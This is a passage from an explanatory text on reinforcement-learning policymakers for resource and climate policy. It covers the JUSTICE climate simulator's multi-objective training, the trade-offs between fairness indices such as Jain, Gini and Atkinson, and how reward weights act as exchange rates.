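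In a 40-round game, an owner would take all 200 flowers in the last round. The learned planner could not make the players do that. In longer simulations with virtual players, pools lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned planner, 105 under proportional allocation and 32 under equal allocation. The planner's policy therefore remained useful well beyond the 40 rounds it had trained for, but most pools still ran out eventually.

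The welfare measure also has to depend on the harvest. In the flower game, the surplus is the flowers, so an empty pool means no reward. In the simulated fishery, the fishers' total revenue hardly depended on the catch, and rewarding revenue alone barely improved the stock.

If the growth condition holds and the resource is valued only for its harvest, a stock term is unnecessary, and a badly chosen reference level can make the policy worse. If the condition fails because the discount factor is too low or the episodes are too short, the designer can correct those settings directly. A stock term is easier to justify when the stock has value beyond the harvest, such as fish that feed seabirds, or when the growth estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

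### Equality as a by-product

The case for omitting a fairness term is weaker, because total surplus does not depend on who receives it. If one player received the whole pool and always put back 143 flowers, that player would keep 57 a round, as much as four players could keep between them. The planner's reward would be the same, but the Gini coefficient would be 0.75 instead of the 0 of an equal split.

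The reward favoured keeping several people in the game only because of how people played. A player left alone in the game tended to put back too much, while groups of four under the learned planners came close to the best amount. Among the planner's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with a higher surplus were also more equal, the reverse of the pattern under proportional allocation. But with a few more rounds of practice, a player left alone might learn to keep 57 flowers, and the reward would then no longer favour equality.

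The four players were also equally productive. If one player's flowers grew by 60% instead of 40%, that player could keep 75 a round from a full pool. A planner that maximised total surplus would then do best by giving that player everything.

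## JUSTICE: a hundred weightings of climate and output

The planner in the flower game put all its weight on total gains, so it aimed at one end of the frontier. A designer who is unsure about the weights can instead train a policy for each of many weightings and compare the outcomes. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) does this for climate policy. In its simulator, JUSTICE, agents representing the world's regions learn policies under 100 weightings of two goals, lower global temperature and higher economic output. Temperature is the counterpart of the fish stock in the fishery, because it reflects the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air.

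### Twelve regions and a climate

JUSTICE is an integrated assessment model, a simulator that links a simple economy to a simple climate. The economist William Nordhaus introduced a well-known one, DICE, in 1992. A later model, RICE, divided the world into regions, and its successor, RICE50+, has 57 regions. JUSTICE takes its economy, climate damages and costs of cutting emissions from RICE50+. Its climate comes from FAIR, a fast approximation of larger climate models. The UN's climate science panel also uses FAIR.

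Biswas and colleagues group the 57 regions into 12 learning agents, including the United States, China, India, Europe and Africa, to keep training manageable. Each simulation runs for 285 years from 2015. Every year, each agent chooses an emission control rate, which is the share of its fossil emissions to eliminate, and a savings rate, which is the share of its output to invest. Both range from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each agent observes its own economic results, the global temperature and the control rates that all agents chose the year before.

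What a region has left is its net output:

net output = gross output − climate damage − cost of cutting emissions

The cost of cutting emissions is proportional to

(a/2) × rate² + (b/5) × rate⁵

where a and b vary by region and year. Going from a control rate of 50% to 100% multiplies the first part by 4 and the second by 32, so the last cuts are by far the most expensive.

### One reward for everyone

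Each year, all 12 regions receive the same two numbers:

temperature reward = 1 / global warming in °C

output reward = sum of the regions' net outputs

Because the rewards are shared, a region gains as much from growth elsewhere as from its own.

The output reward already subtracts climate damage, so regions trained for output alone still have an incentive to cut emissions. The temperature reward adds an incentive that does not depend on the damage estimate. It could represent harms that output leaves out, such as deaths and lost species, just as a stock term in a fishery reward can represent the seabirds that eat the fish.

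The inverse gives the temperature reward an odd shape. Cooling the world from 2°C of warming to 1.5°C raises it by 0.17, while cooling it from 4°C to 3.5°C raises it by only 0.04, although climate damage usually grows faster as the world gets hotter. The formula also prefers swings to stability. A world that spends half its time at 2°C and half at 4°C averages 0.375, while one that stays at 3°C gets 0.333. A policy can therefore score well by keeping the first century cool and letting later ones overheat, and any discounting strengthens that incentive. (Rawat's summary describes this reward as negative temperature, which would value every half degree equally.)

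Rewarding output could push the savings rate too high, because people consume only what is left after saving. If capital earns 30% of output, a common textbook figure, raising the savings rate from 25% to 100% would eventually increase output by about 80% but leave nothing to consume. The paper's main text lists the savings rate among each region's choices, but the appendix gives it as a fixed input from historical data and earlier projections. If the appendix is right, regions cannot raise it and the problem does not arise.

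### From 100 weightings to 22 policies

The training method, MOMAPPO, comes from Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024), in *MOMAland*, a collection of test problems with several agents and several goals. In JUSTICE it works like this:

1. Draw a pair of weights from a uniform distribution, such as 0.3 for temperature and 0.7 for output.
2. Rescale the two rewards. The model counts output in trillions of dollars, and the yearly total can run into the hundreds, while the temperature reward lies between 0 and 1. Without this step, output would decide almost everything.
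3. Train all 12 regions together on the weighted sum.
4. Run the trained regions in the original simulation and record temperature and output separately.
5. Keep the result unless an earlier one dominates it, and drop any earlier result that it dominates.
6. Return to step 1 until all 100 weightings are done.

Each resulting policy is a joint one, with instructions for all 12 regions. Biswas and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, for about 1,000 runs in total, and report a frontier of 22 policies.

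If training always found the best policy for its weights, step 5 would discard very little, since the best policy for any positive weights is on the frontier. Some of the discarded policies were probably near-copies of ones that were kept, because similar weights can favour the same policy. The others fell short of what was possible, and the 22 that were kept may fall short too, since they only had to avoid being dominated by other policies in the batch. Rawat therefore calls the set an empirical approximation of the frontier. More runs could fill some of its gaps, but they could not add outcomes that no weighting can reach.

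It is also unclear how much training each policy received. The paper gives a training budget of 1 million steps, or simulated years. Each policy learns from about 3,500 simulated histories if every weighting gets that full budget, or about 35 if all 100 weightings share it.

### The range of outcomes

Biswas and colleagues pick out three of the 22 policies and compare them with the single policy that RICE50+ recommends.

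| Policy | Net output | Warming | Emission cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Lowest at first, later similar to RICE50+ | Lowest of the three | Largest in total |
| Compromise | Slightly below RICE50+ at first, far above it later | Above 2°C by the end of the 2100s, about 3.5°C in 2300 | Smaller in total, but early |
| Economic | Highest | Highest | Similar in total to Compromise, but less early |
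| RICE50+ | Overtaken by Compromise in the long run | Well below Compromise in the long run | Delayed, with a peak around 2150 |

All three JUSTICE policies cut emissions quickly, including the economic one, which is consistent with the output reward already including climate damage. For the climate policy, the researchers chose one slightly warmer than the coolest on the frontier because its output was much higher, so even choosing the ends of the range took some human judgement.

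RICE50+ maximises a single measure of social welfare based on consumption per person, and uses a conventional solver instead of reinforcement learning. Its policy is near the middle of the JUSTICE frontier, a useful outside check that the learned policies are not badly wrong. The compromise policy does slightly better than the RICE50+ policy on both average temperature and total output.

That small advantage in output is weak evidence that the learned policy is better, because RICE50+ optimizes welfare rather than output. If the JUSTICE regions could choose their savings, some of their extra output may also have come from consuming less. The temperature comparison is even harder to interpret, because Biswas and colleagues attribute the long-run gap in warming to the simpler climate model in RICE50+. Running the RICE50+ emission cuts through FAIR would show how much of the difference comes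 from the policy.

### Equity, measured afterwards

Neither reward includes fairness. Biswas and colleagues examine it only after training, by calculating the Gini coefficient of the 12 regions' emissions in each year. The compromise policy has the lowest average coefficient. Under RICE50+, the coefficient starts at a similar level but climbs to about 0.5 by 2100.

The climate and economic policies are both less equal than the compromise. For the climate policy, the researchers suggest that developing countries may have to limit their emissions while still needing to grow. For the economic policy, they suggest that rich, high-emitting countries probably emit more to drive growth. Both explanations are plausible, but a Gini coefficient cannot confirm them because it does not show which regions emit a lot.

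The climate policy's score may also reflect how the Gini coefficient measures inequality relative to total emissions, which means deep cuts can make emissions look very unequal when few remain. Suppose two regions emit 10 and 8 gigatonnes a year, and cuts bring them down to 1 and 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 gigatonnes to 0.8, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.06 to 0.33.

The index also gives each region equal weight, whatever its population. If India and Japan had the same total emissions, they would count as perfectly equal, although the average person in Japan would emit about 11 times as much as the average person in India. And emissions are only a rough guide to who bears the burden. Biswas and colleagues write that fair policy design needs separate equity objectives, based on factors such as each region's damages and abatement costs.

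### How the frontier discards fairer policies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that eliminating one more gigatonne of carbon dioxide costs 20 billion dollars in Africa and 60 billion in Europe. Two policies are identical except that one makes the cut in Africa and the other in Europe. Warming is the same under both, but world output is 40 billion dollars lower if Europe makes the cut. The policy that makes the cut in Europe is therefore dominated, and step 5 discards it.

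When the reward includes only temperature and total output, the frontier favours cutting emissions wherever it is cheapest, however poor the people there are. Regions in JUSTICE cannot transfer money to each other, so Europe cannot pay Africa to make the cuts, even if both could gain from it. *Enabling assessment of distributive justice through models for climate change planning* notes more generally that a policy with good aggregate results can still harm some people at some point.

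Choosing the most equal of the 22 policies does not solve this. Step 5 may have removed fairer policies, or training may never have produced them, since no weighting rewarded them. A low Gini coefficient within the set shows only that one policy happened to be more equal than the others.

Later work on JUSTICE includes fairness in the objective. *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) calculates a separate frontier for each of several principles of justice. A utilitarian objective, which adds up everyone's welfare, spread emissions cuts roughly evenly across regions. A prioritarian objective, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, led to deeper cuts overall and moved more of them to developed regions. The choice of principle mainly affected how the cuts were divided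 among regions, while their depth depended on which point on the frontier was chosen.

The three researchers also found that value judgements explained over half of the variation in how much the world should cut emissions by 2050, more than uncertainty about the economy or the climate. A narrower selection of principles would have lowered that share, but the finding suggests that the original two-goal frontier held one of the most important choices fixed.

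*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) presents a more general method that learns a set of fair policies. The method promotes balance between objectives rather than between people, so a designer who wanted to protect poor regions would have to make each region's output a separate objective.

### When regions have their own rewards

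The shared reward removes the main obstacle to climate agreements, which is that each country pays for its own cuts while everyone benefits. The obstacle remains in RICE-N, a forerunner of JUSTICE, because each region is rewarded for its own people's consumption. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses RICE-N to test two forms of negotiation: deals between pairs of regions, and a "climate club" whose members put tariffs on outsiders. Compared with no negotiation, both reduced warming and spread the cost of cutting emissions more fairly, but slightly reduced production.

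Agreements without penalties may achieve much less. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained four identical countries that could promise each other cuts. The table shows their results with medium climate damage. Group scores closer to zero are better.

| Penalty for breaking a promise | Group score | Peak warming |
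|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Without penalties, the countries did worse than under a fixed rule of equal effort, which scored −87.1. Under that rule, a country that cut emissions less than the others raised its own score slightly and lowered everyone else's. High penalties stopped the cheating but also discouraged ambitious promises.

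A JUSTICE policy is therefore closer to a plan for a world government than to a forecast of what countries would agree to. A region that loses under the plan cannot refuse it. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that real countries would put their own interests first, and note that the simulator can be switched to individual rewards.

### What the frontier depends on

JUSTICE takes its damage estimates from a study by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, who compared temperature and economic output in more than 1,500 regions of 77 countries. In the formula, a year of warming permanently lowers a region's output, but a year without warming adds no further loss. The coefficients are the same everywhere, so two regions with the same temperatures lose the same share of output, even if only one is rich enough to adapt.

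These assumptions shape the frontier as well as individual policies. If warming did no economic damage, regions trained for output alone would not cut emissions at all, and the two goals would be far apart. With much higher damages, protecting output would require deep cuts, and the goals would nearly coincide. The trade-off across the 22 policies would therefore change with a different damage formula, though a policymaker might mistake it for a fact about the climate. Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues give a similar warning about the basic assumptions of such models in *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*.

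FAIR comes in 1,001 versions that all reproduce past warming but differ in their projections, and Biswas and colleagues leave training across different versions to later work. They also caution that the early emissions cuts are unrealistically fast, because the model has regions start cutting in 2015 and leaves out political and technological delays.

Adding fairness as a third goal would require much more training. With two goals, 100 evenly spaced weightings are about 1% apart. Keeping that spacing with three goals takes 5,050 weightings, before any repeats with different seeds. Biswas and colleagues suggest choosing new weights based on the results so far, which would concentrate training where the frontier still has gaps.

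## Which fairness index to reward

A designer who adds fairness as a goal, in JUSTICE or any other simulator, has to choose a formula for it. The usual indices agree on easy cases but can disagree badly on harder ones. Suppose a policymaker can share 12 units of income among four people as (0, 4, 4, 4), which excludes one person, or as (2, 2, 2, 6), which favours one. Both allocations have a Jain index of 0.75 and a Gini coefficient of 0.25, so a reward based on either index gives the policymaker no reason to prefer one over the other. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 is 1, the worst possible value, for the first allocation and about 0.12 for the second.

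### Gaps at the bottom and gaps at the top

The two allocations tie because they are mirror images. Subtracting each income in (0, 4, 4, 4) from 6 gives (6, 2, 2, 2), which leaves the total, the distances from the mean and the gaps between pairs of incomes unchanged. With the total fixed, the Jain index depends only on those distances and the Gini coefficient only on those gaps.

The four fishers who earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars show the same thing on a smaller scale. Moving 1 thousand from the fisher on 20 to the fisher on 10 raises the Jain index from 0.833 to 0.838 and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.245. Moving it from the fisher on 40 to the fisher on 30 has the same effect on both. The Atkinson index falls from 0.115 to 0.105 in the first case and to 0.113 in the second, so the drop is about six times as large when the money goes to the poorest fisher.

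*A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* also expresses the Jain index as the average ratio of each person's amount to a "fair allocation mark", which is the sum of the squared amounts divided by the total. The mark is 4 for both (0, 4, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 6). The ratios are 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the first allocation and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. Both sets average 0.75, because the favoured person's 1.5 offsets part of the other three's shortfall.

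The three indices agree on how to rank some pairs of allocations. A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income that goes to the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on. If one allocation's curve is at least as high as another's at every point, all three indices rank it at least as high. Aaberge credits Atkinson's 1970 paper with linking the curve to rankings of inequality. When two curves cross, the choice of index can decide the ranking. The curves cross in the example, where the poorest person gets 0% of the income under the first allocation and 17% under the second, but the poorest three get 67% under the first and 50% under the second.

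### How the Atkinson parameter changes the verdict

A third allocation, (1, 1, 1, 9), gives one person three quarters of the total. The table compares it with the other two. Lower values mean more equality in every row except the Jain index.

| Index | (0, 4, 4, 4) | (2, 2, 2, 6) | (1, 1, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
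| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

At ε = 0.5, excluding one person scores the same as giving one person nine units out of twelve. Exclusion scores better below 0.5 and worse above it. From ε = 1 upwards, any allocation containing a zero gets the worst possible score, 1. At ε = 1, even (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 11.97), which scores 0.98, therefore ranks as fairer than (0, 4, 4, 4). A designer who uses ε = 1 by default accepts this ranking, perhaps without knowing it.

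### Shared properties and what they cost

Jain, Gini and Atkinson have three properties in common, and each has a price.

A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one improves the score, provided it is smaller than the gap between them. The exception is the Atkinson index with ε of 1 or more, which stays at 1 when somebody has nothing. This property covers only transfers that keep total income fixed, so it doesn't limit how much income a policymaker may destroy to make incomes more equal.

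Multiplying everyone's income by the same positive number leaves all three indices unchanged. The choice of currency therefore doesn't matter, but (1, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) both count as perfectly fair. All three indices also improve if a policymaker turns (2, 2, 2, 6) into (1, 1, 1, 1), even though three people lose half their income and the fourth loses five-sixths. Lan (2019) points out in *Fairness* that, by such a measure, an allocation that leaves resources unused can be as fair as one that uses them all.

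Copying the population also leaves the scores unchanged. If a million towns each divide their income as (0, 4, 4, 4), the scores for all four million people are the same as for one town. This makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it also means that the total number of excluded people doesn't affect the scores. The AI Economist's stretched Gini coefficient lacks this property. It is 0.333 for one group of four with incomes (0, 4, 4, 4) and 0.286 for two such groups together.

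In *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010) set out five axioms and looked for all the formulas that satisfy them. Under the starvation axiom, an equal split between two people must be at least as fair as giving one of them everything. The partition axiom relates the fairness of a whole group to the fairness within and between its parts. They proved from the five axioms that transfers from richer to poorer people improve fairness, so they did not need to assume it.

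The axioms lead to a family of formulas with a parameter β. For β below 1, and with p₁ to p_N as the people's shares of the total, the score is

f = (p₁^(1−β) + … + p_N^(1−β))^(1/β)

At β = −1 this is N times the Jain index. One can think of it as an effective number of people served. For (0, 4, 4, 4) it is 3 at every β. For (2, 2, 2, 6) it is 3 at β = −1, about 3.5 as β approaches 0 (where the formula becomes one based on entropy, a measure of spread from information theory), and 3.7 at β = 0.5. So the axioms rule out many formulas but don't settle whether exclusion is worse than favouritism, because that depends on β, which somebody still has to choose.

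### From a ranking to a reward

An economist who compares countries mostly needs an index that ranks them correctly, but a weighted reward also depends on the distances between scores. Lan compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). Dividing the smallest share by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the first allocation looks 33 times as fair. The Jain index gives 0.86 and 0.41, so it looks about twice as fair. Moving from the second allocation to the first would add 0.45 to a reward that uses the Jain index with a weight of 1, 0.37 to one that uses 1 − G and 0.64 to one that uses 1 − A with ε = 1. Replacing one index with another without adjusting the weight therefore changes the trade-off between fairness and every other goal.

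The distances also decide how much a policymaker can learn at each stage. The next table shows two people sharing 2 units.

| Split | Jain | 1 − Gini | 1 − Atkinson (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving two people from 1.1 and 0.9 to an equal split raises the reward by 0.01 with the Jain index, 0.005 with Atkinson and 0.05 with the Gini coefficient. Gini gives the larger gain because, with two people, it changes at a constant rate all the way to equality. If the other terms in the reward vary by 0.1 from step to step, the policymaker will struggle to find gains as small as those from Jain and Atkinson.

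Jain and colleagues show that their index equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A score of 0.98, like those in the simulated fishery, therefore means a standard deviation of 14% of the mean, and removing that variation would add only 0.02 to the reward. The indices can differ only slightly when scores are this close to 1, which is probably why Danassis and colleagues obtained similar results with all three.

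Moderate inequality also limits how low the index can go. According to Jain and colleagues, if the largest share is at most K times the smallest, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)². This minimum is 0.89 for K = 2 and 0.75 for K = 3, which the allocation (2, 2, 2, 6) reaches. A fairly equal economy therefore uses only the upper part of the index's range.

Jain and colleagues preferred their index to the coefficient of variation partly because a number between 0 and 1 is easier to interpret. Training doesn't require an easily interpreted number, so a designer could subtract the coefficient of variation from the reward and still publish the Jain index. This penalty ranks allocations in the same order as the Jain index and keeps a steady slope near equality.

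### When somebody has nothing

The Atkinson index with ε = 1 has the opposite fault. It stays at 1 as long as anyone has nothing, whatever happens to the others. If two people out of four have nothing, helping only one of them earns no reward. A policymaker that explores by small random changes might therefore never learn to help both.

The score improves sharply once nobody has zero income. Taking a total of 0.01 units from the three people with 4 in (0, 4, 4, 4) and giving it to the fourth lowers the index from 1 to 0.70. This transfer is less than a thousandth of total income and leaves the fourth person effectively excluded, yet it closes about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. The same transfer raises the Jain index only from 0.750 to 0.751.

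Programmers often avoid the zero by adding a small constant to every income, but the index then depends heavily on the constant's size. For the incomes (0, 4, 4, 4), adding 0.01 to each gives an Atkinson index of 0.70, and adding 1 gives 0.16. The constant looks like a numerical safeguard, but it determines how heavily the index penalizes excluding someone. Choosing ε below 1 is more transparent.

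When everyone has nothing, the Jain and Atkinson indices divide zero by zero, just as the Gini coefficient does. Scoring that case as perfect equality would reward the policymaker for a total collapse.

### Fair at each step or fair over time

Suppose two fishers share a berth that holds one boat. They take turns, so their incomes are (1, 0) one day and (0, 1) the next. The Jain index is 0.5 on each day, but over both days each fisher has earned 1 and the index is 1. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0, and the Atkinson index with ε = 1 falls from 1 to 0.

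If the same fisher used the berth every day, the index would also be 0.5 each day. A reward based on daily incomes therefore cannot teach the policymaker to make the fishers take turns. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) calls this kind of score "myopic" or "instantaneous" fairness. The paper also explains why aiming for fairness over the whole history instead is difficult. The policymaker has to observe what everyone has received so far, and as those totals grow, so does the number of situations it has to learn to handle.

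The paper's remedy is to discount the past much as reinforcement learning discounts the future. In its simplest form, the policymaker keeps one number per person and updates it at every step:

record = d × previous record + latest income

With d = 0.9 and incomes of at most 1, no record can exceed 10, however long the episode. The fishers who take turns have final records of about 5.3 and 4.7, which give a Jain index of 0.997. The index falls to 0.9 with d = 0.5 and back to 0.5 with d = 0. But at d = 0.9, income from 50 steps ago counts for only about 0.5% as much as income today, so a person whom the policymaker neglected for a long time early on soon has no claim to compensation.

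*Measuring fairness* (Lan and Chiang, 2011) extended the axiomatic approach to allocations that vary over time, but a designer cannot use axioms to decide which period matters. Adding up income over a year makes sense for people who can save, but a household that cannot save may go hungry in months without income even if its yearly total is average. Adding up income also makes sense only if the same people stay. In the simulated fishery, new buyers replace the old ones at every step, so the policymaker can never compensate a buyer later for a bad deal.

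### Equal amounts of what, and among whom

The fishery model illustrates how much the choice of quantity in the index matters. Each fisher's catch is proportional to effort times skill. Suppose two fishers catch a single species and one lands twice as much as the other. They may work equally hard but one has half the skill, or they may be equally skilled but one works half as hard. The table gives the Jain index in each case.

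| Quantity to equalise | Half the skill | Half the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Catch per unit of effort | 0.9 | 1 |
| Catch per unit of effort × skill | 1 | 1 |
| Access to the fishery | 1 | 1 |

Equalising catch per unit of effort would protect a less skilled fisher without rewarding anyone for staying at home. The third row is 1 in both cases because the model divides the catch exactly in proportion to effort. A fairness term based on catch per unit of effort would therefore be constant, and a designer might mistake the perfect scores for success.

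The computer network in Jain and colleagues' report has the same feature. In their simple model, all users wait equally long for a response however much data each may have in transit, so fairness of response time is always 1, but fairness of throughput can fall to 0.75. Jain and colleagues also suggest dividing each amount by what the person needs and capping the result at 1, since getting more than they need makes nobody happier. If two farmers need 10 and 30 units of water and 30 are available, giving them 15 each scores 1 on raw amounts but 0.90 on needs. Giving them 10 and 20 scores 0.90 on raw amounts and 0.96 on needs.

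Utility is often closer than income to what a designer cares about, but it works poorly in these indices. The Jain index requires non-negative amounts, and workers in the AI Economist can have negative utility when they work a lot for little income. Utility also has no natural zero, so adding the same constant to everyone's utility changes the index without changing how anyone feels. For example, utilities of 1 and 3 have a Jain index of 0.80, and adding 10 to both raises it to 0.99.

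A fairness index also depends on whether it compares individuals or groups. Suppose two harbours each have one fisher earning 1 and another earning 3. An index over harbours shows perfect equality, while the Gini coefficient over the four fishers is 0.25. A regulator who wants to protect small boats needs an index over boats, and possibly a second one over harbours if the law also protects coastal towns.

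### One function instead of two terms

A designer can avoid a separate fairness term by rewarding a single welfare function of what the agents receive. Three are common:

- Generalised Gini welfare sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each rank a weight that falls from one to the next.
- Nash welfare multiplies everyone's returns, or equivalently adds up their logarithms.
- Maximin counts only the person with the least.

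The generalised Gini row below uses weights of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, which halve with each rank.

| Welfare function | (0, 4, 4, 4) | (2, 2, 2, 6) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Gini | 1.87 | 2.27 | 1 | 3 |
| Nash (product) | 0 | 48 | 1 | 81 |
| Maximin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

All three rank shared poverty well below shared plenty, which the scale-free indices cannot do, but the three differ over exclusion. Nash welfare and maximin prefer (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 4, 4, 4), even though the total income is only a third as large. The generalised Gini with these weights does not. With four people, the generalised Gini prefers (2, 2, 2, 6) to (0, 4, 4, 4) only if its first and last weights add up to more than a half. In Sen's measure, those weights are 7/16 and 1/16, which add up to exactly a half, so the Gini coefficient gives both distributions the same score.

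Maximin gives the weakest learning signal of the three. It scores (2, 2, 2, 6) and (2, 2, 2, 2) the same, so a policymaker has no reason to avoid wasting four units. Nash welfare is useful when people's returns are in different units, because it multiplies the returns together. Doubling one person's scale doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same.

These functions are closely related to the indices. Engineers use a family called α-fairness, which sums x^(1−α)/(1−α) over everyone's income x. At α = 0 this is total income, at α = 1, where the formula is undefined, Nash welfare replaces it, and as α grows it approaches maximin. α-fairness ranks allocations exactly as mean income × (1 − A) does, where A is the Atkinson index with its parameter ε set to α. A designer who switches to Nash welfare is therefore still using an Atkinson index, but combining it with income by multiplication,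 as in the AI Economist, instead of adding it with a weight.

### Learning a welfare function

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need rewards at each step that add up to the goal. Nash welfare uses the logarithm of each person's whole return, which generally differs from the sum of the logarithms of their daily rewards. For the two fishers who take turns, adding up daily logarithms gives minus infinity because each has days with a reward of zero, even though their returns of 1 and 1 are equal.

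*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) solved this for policies that learn only from a fixed set of records. In one test, a program moves through four connected rooms with three goals, each treated as a separate objective. It learned from records of 300 random walks.

| | Random walks | Trained on the sum | Trained on Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Jain index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
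| Nash welfare (sum of logs) | −16.10 | −17.33 | −10.77 |

Maximising the sum of the three returns favours the nearest goal. Training on Nash welfare instead lowered the total by about 5% and made the returns almost equal, even though the objective did not include the Jain index.

The method also finds weights for the objectives, but maximising a fixed sum with those weights may not recover the best policy. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action gives two objectives (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1). The best policy for Nash welfare picks the first action 58% of the time, for average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The matching weights are the inverses of those returns, 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights, both actions score exactly 2, so every mixture of them maximises the weighted sum. FairDICE removes the tie with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. Maximising Nash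 welfare and maximising the weighted sum then have the same unique solution.

On five simulated-robot tasks with two objectives, FairDICE's Nash welfare was competitive with or better than the best that existing methods reached across 30 weightings. Learning from records would suit a government that cannot try out random taxes on its citizens. But the quality of the records limits how good the policy can be, and Kim and colleagues caution that its performance also depends on how far the designer lets it depart from them.

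Siddique and colleagues trained policies on generalised Gini welfare and proved that memory can help. In their example, two objectives have received 10 and 0 so far, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The weights are 0.8 for the worse-off objective and 0.2 for the other. If only the last action's rewards count, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. If past rewards are included, (0, 10) brings the totals to 10 each and scores 10, while (5, 5) brings them to 15 and 5 and scores 7.

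They also proved that choosing actions at random can do at least as well as a fixed choice, and argued that the best policy for generalised Gini welfare is always among those that maximise some weighted sum. The second result holds only if random choices are allowed. Suppose the only fixed policies give (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third has the highest welfare, 4 against 2, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of (5, 5) and a welfare of 5, but in any single episode one side gets 10 and the other nothing. A lottery for a fishing licence is likewise fair on average, and whether that is enough depends on how often people can enter.

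The experiments covered three tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting resources on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. Siddique and colleagues' methods had the highest welfare scores in all three, as expected, since the rival methods were trained on other objectives. The version with both memory and random choices also covered the range of possible trade-offs at least as well as its rivals by a standard measure. This result is more informative, although in the advertising task the differences were far smaller than the margins of error. In the resource task, this version's returns were less equal than those of the other two fair versions, but it had the highest welfare because it collected more in total.

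Neither paper tests an economic policy or includes taxpayers or fishers who adapt to what the program does. The results show that programs can learn these welfare functions, but we don't yet know how well that works when the population is learning too.

### The case for a separate index

A separate index has practical advantages that tend to be undervalued in theoretical comparisons. Finance ministries already publish Gini coefficients, and a Jain index of 0.1 is easy to explain as the value when a tenth of the people share everything equally. A change in α is much harder to explain, and Lan remarks that it is unclear what it means to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2.

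Separate terms also make a disappointing trained policy easier to diagnose. The designer can see whether income or equality fell, and can change the weight without redefining either. In a single welfare function, one parameter sets both the attitude to inequality and how much income is worth giving up to reduce it. A city that must meet a legal target for equal access may want to make those two decisions separately.

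A designer can use a fairness index without putting it in the reward. Kim and colleagues trained on Nash welfare and reported the total and the Jain index alongside it. Readers get the familiar numbers, and the policymaker isn't trained on measures with flat spots. The designer still has to check these numbers, because a policy can score well on Nash welfare and miss an equality target that the public cares about.

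## Why a weight is not a measure of importance

A regulator who gives fishers' income, buyers' welfare, the fish stock and fairness a weight of 1 each treats the four goals equally only if a change of 1 is equally important on every scale. A weight multiplies a number that has units, so it works as an exchange rate. If goal A has weight w_A and goal B has weight w_B, the regulator will give up as much as w_B / w_A units of A for one more unit of B. Whether that is a good trade depends on how large a unit of each is.

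### What equal weights meant in the fishery

The simulated fishery shows how much the units can differ in scale. The sizes below are estimates from the model's parameters, not figures that Danassis and colleagues report.

The buyers' budgets average 0.5 and there are as many buyers as fishers, so fishers can earn at most about 0.5 each. The unfished stock of each species is about 5.06 units, so the stock penalty would be about −5 if a species vanished. The estimate for buyers is rougher and assumes that they value the fish they get at about 0.75 a unit. The last column covers the market and the five trained policymakers.

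| Term in the reward | Market prices | Equal weights | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers' average revenue | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Buyers' average utility | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Stock penalty | −1.72 | −1.44 | 0.40 |
| Fairness (Jain index, buyers) | 0.98 or more | 0.98 or more | 0.002 |

The last column matters most. A term that is large but never moves gives the policymaker nothing to learn from, apart from its effect on how long an episode lasts. The stock penalty moved about 200 times as far as the fairness index, so equal weights gave the stock far more pull. (An index of each single step could move more than these scores, which probably come from totals.)

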